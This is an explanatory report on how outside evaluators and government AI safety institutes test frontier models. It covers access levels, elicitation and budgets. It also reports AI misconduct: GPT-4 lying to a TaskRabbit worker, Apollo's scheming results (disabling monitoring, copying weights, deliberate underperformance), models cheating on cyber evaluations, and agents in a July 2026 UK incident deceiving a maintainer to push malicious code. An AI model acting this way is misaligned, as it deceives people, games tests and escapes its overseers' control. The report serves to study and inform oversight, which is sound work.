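# Third-party evaluators and government AI safety institutes: how outside testing of frontier AI models works

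## How governments and private groups came to test frontier models

An evaluation, or "eval", is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, scored against set criteria. Some evaluations are like exams, with hundreds of questions on virology or computer security that software marks. Others give the model a computer and a goal and record how far it gets. The evaluations relevant here concern harm. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) includes among their subjects cyber, chemical and biological misuse, a model's ability to act on its own, and the strength of the safeguards that should make it refuse dangerous requests.

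Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that build them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others) run their own evaluations, and since 2023 a small group of outsiders has tested them too. A third-party evaluator is a government body, non-profit or company that tests a model it did not develop. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a US government centre that has been renamed twice, the American non-profit METR, and Apollo Research, which began in Britain. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, which examines a model before its developer releases it.

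### What developers' own tests left out

A developer usually reports its tests in a system card, a document it publishes alongside the model. In the card for GPT-4, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields from nuclear risk to education, to probe the model for weaknesses. OpenAI chose the experts itself, and it admitted that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already worried about.

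A company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest. If it wants to release the model, it has reasons to choose easy tests or to stop looking once the results seem good enough, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, makes this argument and adds that realistic tests of whether a model helps with a weapon or a cyberattack often depend on highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, which a state body is better placed to use. The institute also thought the science was too new for outside tests to certify any model as safe.

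### ARC Evals and METR

The test that did most to start the field took place before GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Californian non-profit whose testing team was called ARC Evals. The team tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, which would mean getting money, renting servers and setting up copies of itself with no human in charge. OpenAI called this risk speculative. According to the team's fuller report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), early testing matters because limiting what a system does may become much harder once it can replicate autonomously.

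ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then gave this program a cloud server, a little money and an account for calling a language model, and looked at whether it could earn more money, copy itself and make itself more robust. The team also tried individual tasks separately: phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding traces, and hiring people through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit.

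In the TaskRabbit task, which became famous, GPT-4 needed a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that ARC's full report describes heavy human help. Because of that help, the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have run the whole scheme alone, though it is decent evidence that the model could produce a fitting lie when a situation called for one.

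Overall, ARC found that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself. But the team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had access to the final version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test that version before anyone could judge it reliably. A model may fail a task only because the tester did not try hard enough to bring out its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Evaluators now call this effort elicitation.

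ARC Evals ran the same kind of test on Claude, Anthropic's model. Its 2023 report describes testing four simple agents, built from GPT-4 and Claude with supporting software, on 12 tasks relevant to replication. All four were far from being able to replicate, though the quality of the prompts and software seemed to matter a good deal. By 2024 OpenAI was running replication tasks itself, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a score of 0% over 100 trials.

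In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and that December it became METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR also promoted what it called responsible scaling policies, under which a company ties its safeguards to the abilities it measures in its models. METR now describes its purpose more broadly, as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. This includes studying what an agent can do, whether it might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone would catch it.

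### Apollo Research and the scheming study

Apollo Research, founded in 2023, initially focused on deception by AI models. Its central concept is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues an aim that its developers or users do not share, while hiding its intentions or abilities. In early 2024, testing for scheming mostly meant checking whether a model had the abilities it would need to scheme. Apollo tested GPT-4o for OpenAI by examining whether the model could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs, and thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme in a catastrophic way.

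In December 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, which put six models through six tests. In each test the model worked as an agent that could read files and run commands. Its instructions gave it a goal, and the files contained a reason to deceive. In one test, an agent assigned to speed up renewable energy read that its operators were about to replace it with a model that had a different aim, and found that it could copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to the new server. In another, a model about to take an arithmetic test read that a high score would lead its developers to train the skill out of it.

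Five of the six models schemed in at least one test: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o did not. Some models tried to switch off monitoring, some copied what appeared to be their weights, and some got arithmetic questions wrong on purpose. After o1 had schemed, it kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions.

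The study is best read as showing that models can scheme. It does not measure how often they do so in ordinary use, because the scenarios were artificial and in most of them the instructions pressed the model to pursue its goal above everything else. A sceptic could also say that the models were playing out a story the researchers had set up. However, the models' written reasoning often laid out the deception as a plan, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes underperformed on purpose even when its instructions gave it no goal.

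Even so, the arithmetic result is a problem for the whole field, because a low score no longer proves a lack of ability if a model can fail a test deliberately. Only two months earlier, the AI Security Institute had raised the possibility of models failing chosen tests as a concern for the future. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can change how they behave.

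### Governments join in

British ministers announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived to lead it in June, the responsible department employed only one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI risk, and a smaller group of 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on safety evaluations. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and now has over 100 technical staff.

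The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the first wave. As of October 2024, only the UK institute had published substantial evaluation work. The US institute, with about a dozen staff, had mostly published plans, and Japan's intended to draw on research done elsewhere. The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and late that year they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of o1.

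An international network grew out of these ties. The US convened its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on shared good practice for evaluations.

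Developers do not need approval from UK AISI, the US centre, METR or Apollo to release a model, and none of the four can block a release. The European Commission's AI Office is the exception in the network, since it enforces the EU's AI Act as well as working on evaluations. Araujo and colleagues see some benefit in the lack of power, which they say kept the first institutes small, expert and out of political fights. They also suggest that companies cooperate with government testers partly because they fear tougher rules if they refuse. If so, the arrangement depends on a threat that the institutes do not control, and it weakens whenever a government promises not to regulate.

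### Three renamings

On 14 February 2025 the UK institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics thought the institute was narrowing its focus towards national security. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected in particular to the exclusion of bias.

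The institute's work since then only partly fits that reading. Bias was not among the four priorities it had listed in October 2024, so the announcement ruled out future work on bias more than it ended existing work. The AI Security Institute's *About* page also still lists alignment (whether models behave as intended), human influence and society's resilience to AI alongside cyber misuse.

The United States made a bigger change in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had passed for too long under the guise of national security. A week earlier he had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. NIST (2025)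 described the new centre as industry's main contact in government for testing.

Some accounts of the US AI Safety Institute's renaming emphasized continuity. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), written when officials had a different name in mind, reported that an early draft of the announcement kept largely the same responsibilities. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission. Testing did continue, but the critics who saw a break have the stronger argument because the institute's priorities changed. US AISI had planned to work broadly on near- and long-term safety problems, including ways to detect AI-generated content. Its successor concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assesses rival countries'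 models, and has the job of resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

The third renaming seems to have changed little except the wording. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed on 29 September, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use. President Trump explained, "It's not artificial, it's super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By 12 October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page closely match those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

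The word "evals" now refers to the field of testing as well as to the tests themselves. A team had it in its name, ARC Evals, in 2023, and by May 2024 METR was advertising for engineers to join an "Evals Project". People in the field now say they work in evals, and they call METR and Apollo evals organisations.

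## How an evaluation is run and what it requires

New third-party evaluators will probably start with automated tests, which include multiple-choice and open-ended questions, according to the best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes.

Testing an agent is harder because the evaluator has to supply the agent's tools, a safe place to use them, and a way to tell whether the agent reached its goal.

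### A test in Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect, its open-source framework for building and running evaluations, in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation starts with a dataset of tasks. A solver, which may be a single prompt or an agent with tools, works on each task. A scorer grades the result, and a log records what happened. If the model can run code, it does so in an isolated environment called a sandbox.

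McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used Inspect to run six models on several public benchmarks. One was TerminalBench 2.0, whose tasks involve working at a computer's command line. The researchers' dataset had 86 of these tasks. For each task, the model received instructions and two tools, one for typing commands and one for running Python code. It then repeatedly reasoned in writing, called a tool, read the output and decided what to do next.

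Each attempt could use up to 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Whenever the record of the attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so that it could keep going. It could submit an answer and try again up to 999 times. In one version of the experiment, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was correct. In the other, it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer.

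The model's commands ran in a sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that a sandbox limits what a model can reach outside the test. A sandbox does not necessarily block internet access, which mattered a great deal in July 2026.

For TerminalBench, small programs scored each attempt as a pass or a fail by checking whether the finished work did what the task required. UK AISI's cyber tests are just as easy to mark, because the agent has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. Medical answers are less clear-cut, so a second model graded each one against criteria that doctors had written, though a grading model can also make mistakes.

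Every model made five attempts at each task in each version of the experiment. Evaluators can check the logs to see why a model failed, or whether it succeeded in the way they intended.

According to UK AISI, Apollo dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its cloud evaluation platform on Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes also use it. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Shared software makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test, though a flaw in Inspect could affect many evaluators at once.

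Large testing programmes need a good deal more than Inspect. In June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the surrounding systems, with code where it could release it. The playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework.
- Isolate matches the containment to the risk of the work.
- Connect manages and audits calls to the companies' models and controls their cost.
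- Run gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- Scale uses supercomputers to host the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

UK AISI's reason for publishing all this was that nearly every team attempting serious evaluation had been building it from scratch.

### Why effort changes the result

Weak elicitation, the problem with ARC's test of GPT-4, can hide much of what a model can do. An older UK AISI explainer cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

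The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model attempt a task more than once. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 23% for five, 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. An evaluator who gives the model five attempts at such a task will see only failures 77% of the time, even though the model succeeds on average once in twenty attempts.

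The formula applies to one task at a time. A model that scores 5% on a whole test might have a 5% chance on every task, in which case fifty attempts would solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve the same one task in twenty and never the others, in which case fifty attempts would add nothing. Repetition also helps attackers only if they can tell which attempt worked and the failures do not expose them.

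An evaluator can allow one long attempt, in which the agent notices and corrects its errors, instead of many separate attempts. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* shows that these two ways of using compute have different effects, so the formula cannot predict what a longer attempt would achieve. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where the agent had to keep working in the same environment.

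UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a briefing from July 2026, shows how much the token budget matters in cyber tests. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took as many as 50 million. The institute also estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task the model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

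Low token budgets also make progress look slower. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, UK AISI estimated that models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts them off first, and newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones.

More compute does not always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Large budgets may also be unrealistic, since few criminals would spend so much on a single target. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve across budgets, which shows what both well-funded groups and people with little money could achieve. This is better than choosing one budget, particularly since token prices tend to fall and an attack that is expensive today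 may soon be cheap.

Producing these curves is expensive, however. The full agent evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* requires five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Testing one model can therefore use up to about 27 billion tokens, which would cost nearly $27,000 at $1 per million tokens. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models on nine benchmarks for one academic leaderboard cost about $40,000. It also describes an experiment in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up.

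Cheaper methods can answer some questions. Twenty runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, but the researchers still found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. More money does not help much when testers have only days with a model before its release, as some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

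### Budgets, staff and computers

UK AISI has £66 million a year, 100 or more technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It shares those facilities with other users, so their value is a poor guide to how much computing it can devote to evaluations. Still, no other government institute described here has comparable resources.

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). This is strange, since most of the leading developers are American. The small budget also limits what the US centre could do with better access to models, because long agent tests need people to build them and read the results, as well as computers to run them.

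METR and Apollo are private organisations, and both depend on Inspect. Apollo said the framework had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". British public money therefore pays for some of the private evaluators' basic tools as well as the government's own tests.

### Cheating

Too little effort makes a model look weaker than it is, while cheating can make it look stronger. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the scope of a task, or against its rules, that gives the model an unintended shortcut to its goal. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

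The institute tested five models on cyber tasks, without prompting any of them to cheat. It used another language model to review each attempt and label suspicious actions. The researchers adjusted this monitor to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating they had found by hand. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so the measured rates of cheating are minimums.

All five models cheated or tried to. The rates, each from 475 attempts, appear in Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*:

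| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and UK AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a substantial effect.

Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Evaluators count looking up a published solution as cheating, even though a real attacker would do it too, because they want to know whether a model could break into a system for which nobody has published a solution.

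When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes said that the rules allowed it. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Models can cheat on evaluations, so UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a score. They believe cheating has not inflated any of their published results, but they cannot rule out a case that everyone missed. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The US centre, CAISI, searched the records of its past tests and found models that had succeeded by cheating, including some that had found walkthroughs of cyber challenges online.

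### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to measure than cheating, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Test environments may also contain more clues than their designers realise. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

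That experiment shows that the agent could find out where it was, but not that this changed its behavior. A model that recognizes a test might behave unusually well because it expects to be watched, or it might take risks it would otherwise avoid because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

Whether a model can tell it is being tested matters less in a test of ability, as long as the model tries its best. It matters much more in a test of whether the model would deceive people or sabotage their work, because good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by giving agents access to the real internet, but an agent that misbehaves can then affect real people.

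### The incident at UK AISI

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. To find out what a capable attacker could do with the models, staff gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent was acting against a real software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

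UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to deceive one of its maintainers, who refused the code.

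These figures do not reliably show how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere. The conditions were unusual, and the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The institute also does not know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being careful.

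The agents used internet access that the institute had given them and did not break out of their sandbox, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. This cannot be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

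UK AISI had an earlier warning, described in the cheating study it published a week before it discovered the incident. In another test that a mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert. The institute has since acknowledged that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. OpenAI also underestimated the danger. That same month, its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, Axios reported.

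According to OpenAI, UK AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules for monitoring such tests, stopping them and reporting incidents. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detecting problems after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). UK AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

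The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its evaluation work. Staff must now justify internet access, which is no longer granted by default. The institute now monitors evaluations as they run, aiming to flag or block actions outside the task. It also reassessed the design of its tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions.

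UK AISI described these changes as a first phase, and some risk remains. A monitor has to recognise actions in time to prevent harm, including actions its designers may not have foreseen. Tighter internet controls also make a test less like a real attack, which may lower the agent's measured ability or give it another clue that it is being tested.

The problem persists in newer models. In September, UK AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. But they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being more aware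 that they were in a test. If it came from awareness, the same models might behave worse when they believe the situation is real.

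## What access evaluators get before release, and who decides

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it normally behaves well or does so only because it has noticed that it is being tested. Evaluators would have more evidence if they could look inside the model or read how its developer trained it. Developers mostly decide whether outsiders get this access and how many days they have. In 2026 the US government began to take part in these decisions too.

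*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. More of one does not easily make up for a lack of another. For example, some hidden behaviours are very hard to find without looking inside the model, even for an evaluator who has its full training data.

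### Access to the model

An evaluator with no access before release has to test the product that customers use, so any dangerous ability it finds is already available to them. The product's safeguards may also hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent the evaluator from making enough attempts for a reliable result.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts before release and read its responses. The developer can make it easier to tell a refusal from a lack of ability by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, by switching off the filters that normally screen prompts and answers, and by showing the model's written reasoning. Black-box testing is still weak at finding backdoors (bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger), because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

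Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and some control over them. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each token. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who makes 100 tries has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). But the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is without having to sample it. This works only for the wordings the evaluator thought to check, and a model can word the same instructions in many ways.

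Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning the model on the evaluator's own data, which ARC could not do when it tested GPT-4. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

White-box access lets evaluators examine everything in the model, including its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt) and its gradients (which show how small changes to the network would affect the output). Evaluators can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the model's internal state and see whether a hidden ability appears. This is probably the best hope for catching models that fail tests on purpose, because it relies less on the model's visible behavior. So far the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box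 methods on a closed model.

### Information and time

An evaluator who knows what went into the training data can guess which dangerous subjects a model may have learned, and can check whether the data included the test questions. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain why the model refused to answer a question it could have answered. Details of the safeguards help an evaluator decide where to attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers this kind of information, including descriptions of how their filters work and lists of known weaknesses.

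The developer's own test results also let an outsider check its claims. For example, a company might report only the results it got with safeguards switched on, which would make the model look safer than it would be once somebody found a way around them. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that OpenAI's internal results were consistent with METR's findings. Such an assurance is easy for a company to give, and an evaluator needs the underlying reports to check it.

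Evaluators often lack time more than anything else. With one to three weeks, they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests, build the software an agent needs for an unfamiliar task, or repeat runs that went wrong. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer period requires the developer to support the testers for longer and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model, in which case the public gets a slightly different version from the one evaluators tested.

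Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into "access levels", each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with written reasoning and versions that have fewer safeguards | Outline of the training data and internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
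| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how the model picks tokens | Adds the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and freer fine-tuning | Adds full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

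The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too short to meet even the lowest level. The researchers nonetheless think that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today. This seems right for model access, since companies have already provided most of the required kinds of access at one time or another. Twenty business days may be harder to get because, unlike sharing log-probabilities, a four-week wait delays the release and could let a competitor go first.

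### The security objection

Developers worry that deeper access will leak their secrets. Someone who analyses enough log-probabilities can work out a model's size and parts of its design, and an outsider with white-box access might recover some of the weights. Criminals could use a helpful-only model, or a list of the weaknesses an evaluator had found in a model's safeguards. Evaluators also tend to work with several competing companies, and may unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another. Staff at the company also have to set up the access, usually in the busy weeks before a launch.

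Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries routinely handle similar risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators carry out only agreed operations through an interface. It can also issue accounts that expire, log what evaluators do, show them the most sensitive documents on site, and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Standard terms and a single contact person would save staff time.

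I find no good answer to this for AL2.

White-box access risks greater losses, and the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use with large models. The July incident at UK AISI also gave developers a new reason for caution, though it endangered outsiders rather than the companies' secrets.

Evaluators also have material to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, they may end up in its training data, and a later model's results on that test would then reveal little about its abilities. Government tests for weapons risks can also contain information that a state does not want to share with a company. Testing a model on the developer's servers increases the risk of exposure, because the developer can record every prompt. One proposed solution is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer where a test can run without either side seeing the other's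 material. Until such tools work at scale, one side has to trust the other with its material, and the developer has more power to insist that the evaluator take that risk.

### From the 2024 complaint to joint tests

In 2024, critics complained that AI companies hardly used external evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access since its 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude. Companies did hire outside experts for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, but each expert typically worked for about ten hours, while an evaluation team might spend 10,000 hours developing its tests. Google DeepMind had gone further than most by giving outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and letting them turn down its safety filters.

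The companies said that sharing models was harder than it looked. Anthropic reported that its work with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support, and co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". METR acknowledged that its own capacity was limited but replied that the companies' reluctance to give access limited testing more, which, if true, means that more money for evaluators would not have helped much.

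According to Computer Weekly, British MPs were concerned by reports that UK AISI could not get some models before release, despite what companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit. Probably no company broke a promise, since the published record of the summit's session on testing contained no specific commitments.

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, which was a real advance in access. They examined both models' abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Companies were able to provide this access within months of METR's complaint, which suggests METR was right that the obstacle had been willingness.

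### The American agreements

US AISI did its part of those tests under agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 its successor, CAISI, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

The agreements allow the centre to test models before release, assess them again afterwards, and do research with the companies. The centre also tests models with reduced safeguards, which gives a better idea of what a model could do for someone who got past them. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

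The number of evaluations does not measure how thorough they were. The centre has five large developers signed up and a small budget, so it may now be offered more models than it can test properly, the opposite of METR's problem in 2024.

### The dispute over British testing

UK AISI depended on the goodwill of American companies, and during 2026 the US government became more involved in deciding who could use their models. In June it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass the models' safeguards. By July the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

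On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. American testers did get the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week, so it had not lost access to all frontier models.

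Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, so either American officials had already reviewed that model or the policy was newer than the official implied.

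The request also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. Neither company publicly explained what it had done, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how far Anthropic was following the government's wishes and how far it was making its own choice.

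On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), called this a softer stance on international safety work. The administration and the companies did not immediately comment.

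Only 17 days passed between the two reports, but when evaluators may get a week or less with a model, a short interruption is enough for them to miss a release. The reversal also allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to. Testing has evidently continued. In a written parliamentary answer on 3 December (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister said that the institute still tested the most capable models before deployment, but did not say which ones.

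### Voluntary or compulsory access

On 8 July, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that UK AISI already had pre-deployment access to the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He cited this access in defending the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

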